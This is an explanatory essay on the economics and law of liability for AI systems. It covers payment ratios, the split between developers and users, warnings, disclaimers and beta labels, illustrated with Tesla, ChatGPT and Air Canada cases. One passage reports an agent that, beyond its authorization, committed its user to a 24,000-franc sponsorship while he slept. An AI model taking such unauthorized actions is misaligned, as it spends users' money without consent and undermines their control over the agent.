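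Lawsuits may also discourage updates. Lawyers advise device makers to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, since plaintiffs may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. If the developer in the running example delayed the improvement from 99.8% to 99.9% by seven years for this reason, its agent would cause $70 million of additional harm. However, the developer has a strong reason not to wait, because every failure in the meantime could lead to another claim.

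AI companies that sell a general-purpose model to many smaller businesses are in a position somewhat like DuPont's. Galasso and Luo expect suppliers to withdraw when harm is hard to predict and their customers are small enough to go bankrupt, and name AI as a likely example. But DuPont could stop supplying implant makers at almost no cost, while selling to other businesses is a large part of what AI companies do. AI companies can also charge more for risky uses or prohibit them. Excess liability would therefore more likely lead them to refuse or restrict some uses, such as medical advice, than to withdraw completely.

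Exempting AI developers would also remove more protection than the exemptions for vaccines and implants did, because regulators had to approve those products but don't have to approve an AI refund agent. In 2008 the US Supreme Court barred many lawsuits over medical devices, but only over devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review.

The evidence on AI companies themselves is mostly statements. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that tort liability could halt the software industry's dynamism. He notes that COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media all have some protection from lawsuits. He also quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said in 2025 that the legal system could be the biggest limit on AI's power, since nobody can deploy AI systems unless a human takes responsibility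 for them. But Microsoft would benefit from lighter liability, and we can't tell how the protected industries would have done without protection. According to Works in Progress, liability for car accidents grew 110-fold in real terms between 1920 and 1970, and cars spread anyway, although much of that cost fell on drivers rather than carmakers.

Ball also reports that cloud computing companies routinely promise to cover their customers' losses from low-risk uses. They would be unlikely to do this if they expected ruinous losses, so any chilling effect is probably concentrated in riskier uses such as medicine.

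Lawsuits also depend on what the public can find out. Between 1999 and 2019, the Food and Drug Administration kept 5.8 million reports of device problems out of its public database. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits rose with the number of publicly searchable reports but not with the number of hidden ones. Like the hidden reports, an AI agent's small errors are out of public view, while a fatal crash involving a driverless car is public within hours.

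The same developer may therefore pay too much for some failures and too little for others. In the previous section's example, 1% of the agent's failures caused half the harm. If the developer expected to pay four times the harm for those serious failures and a twentieth of the harm for the rest, its average payment ratio would be about 2, which looks excessive. Serious failures would happen half as often as is best for society, and small ones about four and a half times as often as is best. A cap on damages would leave the small failures just as common.

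## Dividing liability among developers, deployers and users

Businesses that use the agent in the running example can also prevent harm by having staff check its work. Suppose a check costs 30 cents per task and catches half of the agent's mistakes before they hurt anyone. The average mistake then does $500 of harm instead of $1,000, so the best level of reliability for the agent, measured before staff check its work, falls to about 99.86%. Society pays $7.1 million a year for prevention, $7.1 million for the remaining harm and $3 million for the checks. The total of $17.1 million is lower than the $20 million it pays at 99.9% reliability without checks.

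Neither side takes precautions if the other pays for all the harm. If the developer pays, a business that checks spends 30 cents and saves nothing. If the businesses pay, they check, but the developer gains from better reliability only if buyers can recognize it. The table is based on the assumption that they can't, and that the developer therefore leaves the agent at 99% reliability.

| Who pays for the harm | Do businesses check? | Reliability before checks | Society's total cost |
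|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No | 99.9% | $20 million |
| Businesses | Yes | 99% | $54 million |
| Half each | Yes | 99.8% | $18 million |
| Best for society | Yes | 99.86% | $17.1 million |

The even split works well here because each check saves the businesses 50 cents in damages, more than it costs. If a check cost 55 cents, the businesses would stop checking, and the total cost would be $21.2 million instead of the achievable $19.6 million.

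### An expert who can check the AI

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, analyze the same problem for an expert who takes advice from an AI system, such as a lawyer deciding whether to settle a case or go to trial. Settling gives her no gain and harms nobody. A trial earns her V, but with probability q the case is bad, and a trial then harms her client by H and damages her reputation by d.

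The AI's accuracy is the probability that it relies on correct information. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its advice is right only half the time, so an AI with 80% accuracy gives the right advice 90% of the time. The lawyer can pay k to check a recommendation, which exposes a hallucination with probability m. Everyone knows the AI's baseline accuracy. The developer can pay to raise accuracy above the baseline, but nobody else can see whether it has done so.

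The paper illustrates the model with numbers that we can read as thousands of dollars. A trial earns the lawyer $4,000, but a bad case that goes to trial costs her client $20,000 and does $4,000 of damage to her reputation. Thirty percent of cases are bad. A check costs $200 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. Without advice she settles, because a trial would lose $3,200 on average once she counts the harm to her client.

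If the lawyer is liable for that harm, she ignores the AI when its accuracy is below about 14%. Between 14% and 89%, she goes to trial only if the AI recommends it and her own check finds nothing wrong. Above 89%, she follows the advice without checking. These choices are also best for society, because she bears every cost of a bad decision. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, since a lawyer who can't see an improvement won't pay more for it.

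If the developer is liable, it improves the AI until another dollar of spending saves only a dollar of expected damages. It still spends too little, because it ignores the lawyer's own losses from bad advice. She now goes to trial whenever the AI recommends it and never checks its advice, since her own expected loss is at most 30% of $4,000.

The table applies the paper's formulas to these numbers. It shows society's average gain per case after subtracting the client's losses, the cost of the checks and the developer's spending.

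| Baseline accuracy | Lawyer liable | Developer liable |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $196 | $0 (developer doesn't sell the AI) |
| 40% | $812 | $604 |
| 65% | $1,582 | $1,580 |
| 80% | $2,044 | $2,189 |
| 90% | $2,360 | $2,601 |

When the AI often hallucinates, the lawyer's checks are worth more than the developer's improvements. As baseline accuracy rises, checks find fewer mistakes, and once accuracy reaches about 65%, the developer's improvements are worth more. Above 89%, nobody would check under either rule, so making the lawyer liable no longer has any advantage. Courts that adopted the better rule for a weak AI would therefore have to change it as the technology improved.

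De Chiara and colleagues find that developer liability is always better when the activity is worth doing even without advice, because the expert then follows a favorable recommendation without checking it, no matter who is liable.

A more accurate AI can also make society worse off. Suppose a bad trial costs the lawyer $20,000 in reputation instead of $4,000. She then has a reason to check even when the developer pays for the client's harm, but only until accuracy reaches 83%, while checking remains worthwhile for society until 96%. If accuracy rises from 83% to 84%, she stops checking, and the average gain per case falls from $2,055 to $1,712. Better checking tools can also lead the developer to invest less in accuracy, because a lawyer who catches more hallucinations reduces the damages the developer pays.

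These conflicts largely disappear if everyone can see how accurate the AI is. The lawyer would then pay more for a more accurate one, and making her liable would lead to the socially best levels of both accuracy and checking.

### Making users pay only when they are careless

A court that can tell whether a user took reasonable care can make liability depend on it. *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule called manufacturer residual liability. A careless operator pays for the harm, a careless victim bears her own loss, and the manufacturer pays if neither was careless, even if nobody can show a defect.

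In the running example, a business that skipped a worthwhile check would pay $1.41 per task in expected damages, so it spends the 30 cents on the check. The developer then pays for all the remaining harm and chooses 99.86% reliability, which reduces society's cost to its minimum of $17.1 million.

Careful businesses pay no damages, so they will use the agent too much unless its price includes the remaining harm of 71 cents a task. A developer that can count tasks can charge for each one, just as a carmaker can charge by the mile. Guerra and colleagues see this as a reason to place the residual liability on manufacturers, who can pass their costs on to operators through the price more easily than operators can pass theirs back.

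De Chiara and his colleagues studied a very similar rule, under which the developer pays only if the expert checked, and found much less favorable results. Some experts check only to escape liability, and they stop once the AI is accurate enough that checking is no longer worthwhile. The developer then owes nothing and stops investing in accuracy.

The two papers define carelessness differently. In the model by Guerra and her colleagues, an operator is careless only if she skips a precaution that is worth its cost, so a business that rightly stops checking a very reliable agent leaves the developer liable. De Chiara and his colleagues fix in advance the duty to check, so their rule works only if courts relax the standard as AI improves. A court may be slow to decide that a professional no longer has to check her sources.

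Courts also need evidence of what each party did. Guerra and her colleagues expect manufacturers to build recording into their products, because a manufacturer that can prove the operator was careless avoids paying. Yao (2026) proposes in *Acting with AI* that courts use an agent's log to find where it went beyond the task the user had authorized. In one of his cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorized it to contact people but not to spend that money, and a complete log would show where it went from outreach to agreeing to the sponsorship.

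The developer usually decides what an AI system's log contains. It has good reason to record that a user ignored a warning, but less reason to record failures that would help a plaintiff prove a defect.

### Users who cannot stay attentive

Unlike the lawyer, who decides whether a check is worth making, a driver supervising a car can't stay alert for hours just by deciding to. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, model a user who must take over whenever the AI meets a situation it can't handle. The less often she has to take over, the less attentive she is, so each takeover becomes more dangerous. Each takeover also takes effort, valued at $40 in their numerical example (stated here in dollars).

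| Autonomy | Chance that she must take over | Harm per takeover | Development cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $10 | $0 | $50 |
| Low | 60% | $20 | $5 | $41 |
| High | 20% | $30 | $25 | $39 |

High autonomy is best for society even though it makes the user least attentive. If users pay for the harm, the manufacturer earns more from the low-autonomy version. If the manufacturer pays for the harm and sells to everyone, it earns $1 from the high-autonomy version and loses $1 on the low-autonomy one, so liability leads it to choose high autonomy.

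The manufacturer may not want to sell to everyone, though. A quarter of users are naive and ignore the harm that inattention causes. They will pay $32 for the high-autonomy version, because it saves them effort. The others will pay $42, because the manufacturer also takes over their liability. By charging $42, the manufacturer doubles its profit to $2 but leaves the naive users without the AI. Society's cost is then $48, compared with $41 if users were liable and everyone had the low-autonomy version.

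The example is incomplete because, with the same numbers, the manufacturer would earn $5.50 by selling only the low-autonomy version, at $26, to users who foresee the harm. Society's cost would then be $44.50. Manufacturer liability raises society's costs in both cases.

Obidzinski and Oytana also consider users who can try to concentrate. Those who know their limits try harder when they are liable for more of the harm. Naive users don't foresee their lapses in attention, so liability does little to make them attentive. This weakens the case for applying Guerra and her colleagues' rule to cars, where an operator's carelessness may be a lapse that the manufacturer could have predicted.

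### Comparative fault on shared roads

Self-driving cars share the road with people who never bought one and whose own care also affects the risk of a crash. In *Automatorts*, a preliminary draft, Talley (2019) extends the standard accident model to these encounters. He assumes that software avoids every accident its designers anticipated and behaves unpredictably in other situations. It makes little sense to ask whether such software was careful at the moment of a crash, so the law has to judge how many situations the designers prepared it for. For example, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had one laser distance sensor (lidar), while its predecessor had seven.

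If a carmaker paid for every crash regardless of what the other person did, that person would have no financial reason to be careful. Suppose lights cost a cyclist $30 a year and cut her expected losses from crashes with self-driving cars from $100 to $40. If the carmaker compensates her fully either way, the lights save her nothing. If a jury would halve her award for riding without lights, she expects to bear $50 of loss without them and none with them, so she buys them. If it would reduce her award by only 20%, the lights save her $20 and she doesn't buy them. Real cyclists also have strong non-financial reasons to avoid being hit, so the effect on them is probably smaller.

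Talley shows that several rules, including ordinary negligence and strict liability reduced by the victim's own fault, can lead both sides to take the best care if courts set the standards of care correctly. Most US states already apply the second rule to defective products. He lists Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island and South Carolina among the few that refuse to reduce product claims for the victim's fault. He also expects the standard of care for people to change, though it could become stricter or looser. A pedestrian who recognizes a driverless car might be reasonable to rely on it to stop, or might be careless to do so.

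Strict liability can discourage people from buying self-driving cars, even safer ones, because the price includes the cost of accidents for which a careful human driver would owe nothing.

Comparative fault also reduces what developers pay. A Florida jury assigned 33% of the blame for a crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance software to the company and 67% to the driver. If every failure of the running example's agent involved a careless user and juries always divided fault this way, the developer's payment ratio would be 0.33 before any punitive damages. The developer would choose 99.83% reliability, and society's cost would be $23.2 million. Dividing fault is worth this loss if it makes users more careful, but it has no benefit if they are inattentive anyway, as naive users are.

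### How jurors divide fault when AI is involved

Jurors may also want to blame the AI itself, which can't be sued. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign that blame in an experiment with 199 US adults. Each judged two of four written scenarios, which involved a fake kidnapping scam, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three.

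Among the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both scenarios, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one. Across all 389 usable judgments, participants did so in 97. They blamed the AI more often when the company had contributed to the harm. They did so in 40% of judgments about the manuscript and 37% of those about the deleted data, compared with 16% for the kidnapping scam and 10% for the weight-loss plan.

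When participants could no longer blame the AI, they moved all of its share to the company in only about a quarter of the 97 judgments. In the other 71, they moved at least part of it to the victim or the user. For example, three participants had each assigned 10% of the blame over the manuscript to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then moved the AI's whole 15% to the company. Another scaled up the other three shares in proportion. The third lowered the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. On a $100,000 loss, the company would owe $55,000 under the first participant's division and $30,000 under the third's, and the most the victim could recover would fall from $90,000 to $75,000.

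When a defendant can't pay, American courts usually redistribute its share by scaling up the other parties' shares in proportion. Against that benchmark, the victim or the user received extra blame in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). This is the better estimate of how often the company is assigned too little blame, unless we think it should be liable for its AI as an employer is for an employee. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%.

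The experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI on the list both times, so participants may have changed some of their answers simply because they reconsidered. Participants also decided alone, without hearing lawyers' arguments or discussing the case as a jury. The scenarios treated the developer and the deployer as one company, so the results don't show how jurors would divide fault between the two. A Colorado law that takes effect in 2027 will require that division in some discrimination cases.

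Small shifts in percentages can matter a lot, because most states deny a victim any compensation if her share of the fault reaches about half. A few, such as Alabama, Maryland and Virginia, do so if she was at fault at all. In a third round, the researchers told some participants about one such rule, or about a rule that can make one defendant pay for the others, and showed them what each division meant in dollars. Participants moved a share across the threshold in only 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 when the rules had no threshold. Those who explained a move usually gave a new argument about the facts and didn't mention the money.

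Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. This rule lets a victim collect everything she is owed from any one careless defendant, who then has to recover the others' shares from them. It would protect her when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to her, as it did in 40 of the 97 judgments. It would also make a careless developer pay more, possibly too much, since a company with 1% of the fault might have to pay the share of a user with 98%.

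### How much the product should do by itself

A developer also decides how much its system does without human involvement. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study this choice for products such as self-driving cars, which can cause ordinary accidents and may also pose a risk of extreme, large-scale harm. Full liability for the extreme harm is impractical, and a developer that pays only for ordinary accidents gives its product too much autonomy.

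Suppose letting the running example's agent approve refunds without review would earn the developer $1.2 million a year, but would cause $1 million of ordinary harm and add $500,000 of expected harm from an extreme event that the developer could never pay for. A developer that pays for exactly the ordinary harm would drop the reviews and make $200,000, while society would lose $300,000. If courts awarded 1.5 times the ordinary harm, the developer would expect to pay $1.5 million and would keep the reviews. Awards above the harm normally make developers pay too much, but here the expected payment equals the total expected harm, so the payment ratio is 1.

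Chen and Hua conclude that raising liability for ordinary losses above the actual harm can benefit society even when it reduces research. When research makes the product safer in general, a well-designed rule can lead to the socially best levels of both autonomy and research. The rule fails when research reduces only the extreme risk. In the example, a $200,000 project that removed the extreme risk but prevented no ordinary accidents would save society $500,000 and the developer nothing, however large the awards for ordinary accidents were. In the version published in *The Economic Journal* in 2026, Chen and Hua add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can work better in this case.

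### Model providers and the firms that build on them

Many deployers build their products on a model rented from another company. Tsoy models one provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that offer customers a chatbot. The provider does some safety training, then negotiates a fee with each firm, which can add safety training of its own. Only the firms pay for accidents.

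The provider's training benefits every firm, but the provider receives only part of that benefit in fees. In one version of the model, firms pay by subscription, and 100 of a firm's own training examples can replace 10,000 of the provider's because they fit its business better. If the provider gets half the gains from each deal, it collects a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The firms make up the shortfall, so the chatbots are as safe as before, but each firm pays separately for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. If there are so many firms that the provider does all the training, a shortfall makes the products less safe.

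Tsoy finds that moving part of the firms' existing liability for accidents to the provider would not solve this problem, because only the fee would change. If the provider takes over $1 of expected damages per task, it charges $1 more, and both sides invest as before.

New liability can raise or lower investment. The incentive to invest is proportional to (1 − a − w) × b, where w is the cost of running the model, b is the accident cost that safety training can reduce, and a is the remaining costs, including accidents that training cannot prevent. All three are fractions of the highest price a customer would pay. Suppose a and w add up to 0.5 and b is 0.1, so the product is 0.05. If new liability adds 0.02 to b and 0.05 to a, the product rises to 0.054 and investment increases. If it adds 0.02 to b and 0.1 to a, the product falls to 0.048 and investment decreases, because the business has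 become less profitable.

Tsoy disagrees with De Chiara's group about whether it matters which company is liable. In Tsoy's model, firms know how much safety training the provider has done before they agree on a fee, and the contract can specify how much they will do themselves. The price therefore reflects safety whichever company is liable. In the model by De Chiara's group, customers can't see the developer's investment, so liability is the developer's only reason to invest. AI companies publish test results but reveal little about their training, so a small business is closer to the customers in this second model, while a bank that can run its own tests on thousands of transactions is closer to the firms in Tsoy's.

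According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, developers of the most advanced models routinely use contracts to shift liability to businesses that have limited ability to test the models. If Tsoy's assumptions hold, such a clause only lowers the developer's fee, but if customers can't judge the model, the clause removes the developer's reason to improve it.

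## What disclaimers, warnings and "beta" labels change

A developer can also try to limit what it pays by excluding liability in its terms of use, warning people that the system makes mistakes, telling them where not to use it, or labeling it "beta" to show that testing is not finished. Companies often combine all four, but each affects lawsuits and accidents differently.

| Text | Whom it binds | Does it change behavior? | Effect on the payment ratio |
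|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term limiting liability | People who accepted it | Hardly, since few read it | Lower wherever courts enforce the term |
| Warning | Nobody, but a court may blame a user who ignored it | Yes, if people notice it and can act on it | Lower if a court finds the warning adequate |
| Instruction on where to use the product | Nobody, but a court may blame a user who ignored it | Little, unless the product enforces it | Lower if a court blames the user for the forbidden use |
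| Beta label | Nobody | May make users more careful or more eager | Lower if consumers come to expect less |

### What a contract term can exclude

Suppose half of the customers in the running example have accepted a term that releases the developer from liability, and courts enforce it. If everyone else recovers in full, the payment ratio falls to 0.5. A developer under strict liability then chooses about 99.86% reliability, which costs society $1.2 million a year (see the fourth section). The customers who accepted the term bear $7.1 million in losses.

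Customers could in principle demand a lower price for giving up their claims, but few people read the terms that waive them, and an airline passenger can't negotiate with the company whose model the airline rents.

US courts generally refuse to enforce disclaimers, waivers and limits on remedies against people whom a new product physically injures. The American Law Institute set out this rule in section 18 of its Restatement Third of Torts: Products Liability. Section 2-719 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law that governs sales of goods in nearly every state, has a similar effect. It lets a seller exclude damages for losses that follow from a defect unless the exclusion is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. Courts presume that the exclusion is unconscionable when a consumer product injures someone, but not when the loss is commercial.

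A carmaker therefore gains little from a disclaimer if its car injures the owner. The developer of a refund agent can gain much more, because most of the agent's failures cause only financial losses. Contract terms thus reduce payments most for purely financial losses, which tort law already covers worst.

The effect of a disclaimer also depends on whether software is a product, which is unsettled. If a court treats an AI system as a service, section 18 doesn't apply, and many states enforce clear waivers of ordinary negligence, such as those that gyms and ski resorts use, but generally not waivers of gross negligence.

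European Union law is stricter. Since 1985, its product liability directive has barred producers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. The revised directive keeps this ban and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. De Chiara and colleagues note that it extends strict liability to AI systems. It covers death, injury, property damage and some data loss, but not purely financial losses, so a customer whose refund was too small would have to rely on other law.

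A contract term does not bind someone who never accepted it, so nothing a carmaker puts in its owner's agreement affects an injured cyclist's claim.

### Passing liability to business customers

Contracts between companies can shift far more liability. Suppose a business pays $50,000 a year for the agent, and its contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. If a fault costs the business $400,000, the developer pays an eighth of the loss. The contract can also include an indemnity, in which the business promises to reimburse the developer for claims that other people bring. The business's customers can still sue the developer, but the business ultimately pays unless it goes bankrupt.

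As the previous section explained, such terms weaken the developer's incentives mainly when the business can't judge the agent's reliability. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for US states, would void any contract term that makes another company indemnify the developer of a highly capable model, and any term in a user agreement that waives claims under the bill. Developers could still indemnify their customers.

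In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if someone sued them for copyright infringement over material that its AI had generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can persuade more customers to use the product and commit the developer to investing in it.

The running example shows why this could be profitable. Suppose businesses can't tell one agent from another and nobody can sue the developer, which therefore stays at 99% reliability. Failures cost businesses $250 each in refunds and lost sales, or $25 million a year in total. If the developer promises to cover those losses, its payment ratio rises from 0 to 0.25, so it raises reliability to 99.8%. Its costs rise from $1 million, all for prevention, to $10 million, half for prevention and half for indemnities. Businesses would pay up to $25 million more for the agent, well above the developer's $9 million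 in extra costs. Society's total cost falls from $101 million to $25 million.

The promise also gives the business less reason to check the agent's work. This matters less for copyright, because a business often has no practical way to find out which existing works its AI's output resembles.

### Warnings that people can act on

A warning can reduce harm and still leave society worse off if it also reduces the developer's liability. Suppose a notice next to every refund asks customers to check the amount, and enough of them do so to reduce the average harm from a failure to $900. The lowest possible total cost to society falls from $20 million to $19 million a year. But if juries also blame customers who ignored the notice for half of their losses, the payment ratio falls to 0.5, the developer chooses 99.85% reliability, and the total cost is $20.1 million, slightly more than it would have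 been without the notice.

People may also have good reason to ignore a general warning. At 99.9% reliability, each task carries $1 of expected harm, so a customer is right not to check the result if checking takes $3 worth of time. If everyone followed the warning, they would spend time worth $30 million a year to avoid less than $10 million of harm.

A warning that appears only when the agent is likely to be wrong is much more useful. Suppose the agent flagged 1% of its tasks and these included half of its failures. Each flagged task would carry $50 of expected harm. Checking all 100,000 of them would cost $300,000 and, if the checks caught 80% of the failures, prevent $4 million of expected harm. This depends on whether an agent can predict its own mistakes, which Rabanser and colleagues tested.

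Instructions on where to use a product raise a similar problem. Suppose a developer tells businesses not to use its agent for disputed charges, where it fails 1% of the time, but they still give it 100,000 of these tasks a year. The agent fails 1,000 times, whereas human staff would fail 300 times. If each failure causes $1,000 of harm, software to block these tasks costs $100,000, and staff cost $250,000 more than the agent, blocking the tasks would save society $350,000 a year. A developer that is liable for the failures will probably block the tasks, but it has little reason to if courts put all the blame on businesses that ignored the instruction.

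American product liability law addresses this partly by ranking design above warnings. The Restatement of 1965 let a seller assume that people would read and heed a warning. Its 1998 successor rejects that assumption. A developer can't rely on a warning that would leave a significant risk if a safer design could reasonably remove the danger. In the third section's example, requiring a person to approve large refunds costs $200,000 and prevents $1 million of losses. A free notice that prevented only $100,000 of those losses would not excuse the developer from adding the approval step.

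### The warnings in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The most detailed ruling on warnings about driving software comes from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His car went through a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him. Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued that June by Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, decided which of their claims could go to trial.

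Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn, since every driver knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she did not consider that danger obvious. She called the name "Autopilot" potentially confusing and noted that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had publicly described the system as safer than human drivers. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. McGee knew he was responsible for the car but thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

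The plaintiffs said that Tesla's warnings were inadequate because the company had not made clear that Autopilot was still in beta, had put its main warnings in an electronic manual that was hard to reach, and had used alerts that did not keep drivers attentive.

One of the two sets of messages Bloom examined appeared on the car's screen and told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Under Florida law, a warning should mention the consequences, such as serious injury or death, and these messages did not. Bloom considered them closer to instructions than warnings, so they did not entitle Tesla to win without a trial.

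The manual mentioned injury and death many times. Bloom wrote that its warnings appeared "accurate, clear, and unambiguous", but she did not decide whether they were adequate. McGee had never read them, which in Florida normally defeats a claim that a warning was inadequate, unless the manufacturer is to blame for the user's failure to read it. The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings said the manual was difficult to reach on the touchscreen, so Bloom let the jury decide whether Tesla was to blame for that failure. The whole warnings claim therefore went to trial, and she made no separate ruling on the beta notice. The jury later assigned Tesla 33% of the blame.

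Under this ruling, a carmaker can cheaply improve its legal position by adding a line about death to its on-screen messages and putting the manual where drivers will see it. McGee's record suggests that these changes would not have made him much safer. He testified that even if he had read the manual, he would probably still have expected the car to stop. He used Autopilot for at least 84% of his driving time and received a warning about inattention roughly every ten miles. Over three months, the system locked him out for the rest of the drive 23 times after repeated warnings. He often got around the lockout by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive. On his last trip, he had been locked out once and was one alert away from a second lockout.

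McGee is only one driver, but the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration studied a larger set of Autopilot crashes and similarly found that the system's warnings had not kept drivers' attention on the road.

A penalty might work better than another warning message. The plaintiffs' engineer, Alan Moore, argued that drivers would pay more attention if they knew inattention would get them suspended from Autopilot for a week. His evidence was thin because it came partly from informal conversations with Tesla owners, but Bloom pointed out that Tesla had since introduced such a suspension.

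Tesla's instructions on where to use the software had the same weakness as its warnings. The manual said that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads. But the car let McGee use it on a two-lane rural road with cross traffic, even though the car could identify the type of road. Florida's consumer-expectations test covers any reasonably foreseeable use, so forbidding a use in the manual doesn't settle who is responsible if the maker could have predicted and blocked it.

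### Disclaimers on chatbots

Disclaimers helped OpenAI in the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*. In May 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely replied that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. In its court filing, OpenAI quoted a line under ChatGPT's text box that read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."

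In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, as Tedone (2026) recounts. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not show damages. The repeated disclaimers were only part of the evidence for the first ground. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open the link he gave it and had no information about the period when the lawsuit began. Those messages were more useful than the general notice because they concerned the answer he was reading. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false.

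The outcome makes economic sense on these facts. Riehl didn't believe the accusation and Walters conceded that he had lost nothing, so the error caused no harm and OpenAI owed nothing for it. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks we can learn only a limited amount from such a weak case, but adds that lawsuits of this kind are pointless if such disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims.

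A disclaimer could shield a developer from liability even when some readers believe a chatbot's false statements. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 false accusations, readers believe a tenth of them despite the notice, and each believed accusation costs the person named $5,000. The harm is $500,000. If courts ask only what a reasonable reader would have believed, and decide that such a reader would have heeded the notice, the developer pays none of it. The person named also has no way to protect himself, because the developer shows the warning to the reader, not to him.

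The Georgia court also rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent merely for releasing a system it knew would produce false statements. It reasoned that accepting this argument would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable however careful it was. The ruling gives some support to Weil's view that courts won't treat release itself as negligent, although it concerned the care that publishers owe in defamation cases.

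A Munich court took a different view of disclaimers in May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, reports that the court granted an interim injunction and held Google directly liable. The court, LG München I (2026), treated the summaries as Google's own content rather than mere search results. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, write that it rejected the defenses that users can check for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The injunction orders Google to stop repeating the falsehood but doesn't compensate the publisher for past losses, and Google has said it will appeal.

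Google told a federal judge in Illinois that the disclaimers accompanying its AI Overviews would keep ordinary users from thinking the overviews conveyed facts, according to the legal news service Mealey's (*Google*, 2026). The Georgia ruling gives developers a reason to keep such notices, whether or not users pay attention to them.

The company that deploys a chatbot has a weaker argument, because it invites its customers to rely on the answers. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that a passenger could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused a refund.

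In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a Canadian small-claims body, ruled for a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed. Air Canada argued that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada also suggested that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told people, which the tribunal called "remarkable."

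*Moffatt* leaves open whether a disclaimer would have protected Air Canada, because the decision mentions none on the chatbot. The airline did rely on its contract terms, but the tribunal rejected that argument because Air Canada never produced them. If the chatbot had told customers to confirm fares with an employee, the tribunal might have found it less reasonable to rely on the answer. But a company that told customers to confirm every answer would lose most of the savings from having a chatbot.

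The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, recovered this purely financial loss because the airline had a duty not to mislead its own customer. The businesses in the running example might owe their customers the same duty, even where the developer owes those customers nothing.

### Releasing a product as a beta

Beta testing is normal in software, and for good reasons. Real use can speed up improvement, and Musk acknowledged that Tesla used its customers' driving data to improve Autopilot. Testing also lets volunteers accept a risk that others would refuse.

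Suppose an early version of the running example's agent is only 99% reliable, and the developer offers it as a beta to businesses that give it 500,000 tasks. It fails 5,000 times, while human staff would have failed 1,500 times, so the test causes $3.5 million of additional harm. If the lessons let the developer release the 99.8% reliable version to everyone six months sooner, they prevent $5 million of harm and the test is worthwhile. If they speed up the release by only one month, they prevent $0.83 million of harm, which is less than the test causes. A developer that owes no damages for beta failures has reason to run the test in both cases.

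Volunteers can't make an informed choice without knowing how often the product fails, and they can't learn that from the word "beta". Google kept the label on Gmail for five years while millions of people used the service. In *Benavides*, Bloom excluded Moore's opinion that using beta software in a car was a significant risk, because he had not explained what the label meant at Tesla or why it made the car more dangerous. The label could still help a developer under the consumer-expectations test, because it can lead ordinary buyers to expect mistakes.

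Volunteers' consent also covers only harm to themselves. McGee had accepted the conditions for Autosteer on his car's screen, but the two people standing by the parked SUV had not. Bloom noted that Florida courts often let bystanders sue over inadequate warnings to someone else. But she dismissed the claim that Tesla had carelessly misrepresented Autopilot, because the plaintiffs themselves had not relied on anything Tesla said. So a bystander who is hurt because a driver wrongly trusted the company's advertising may have no claim over the advertising itself.

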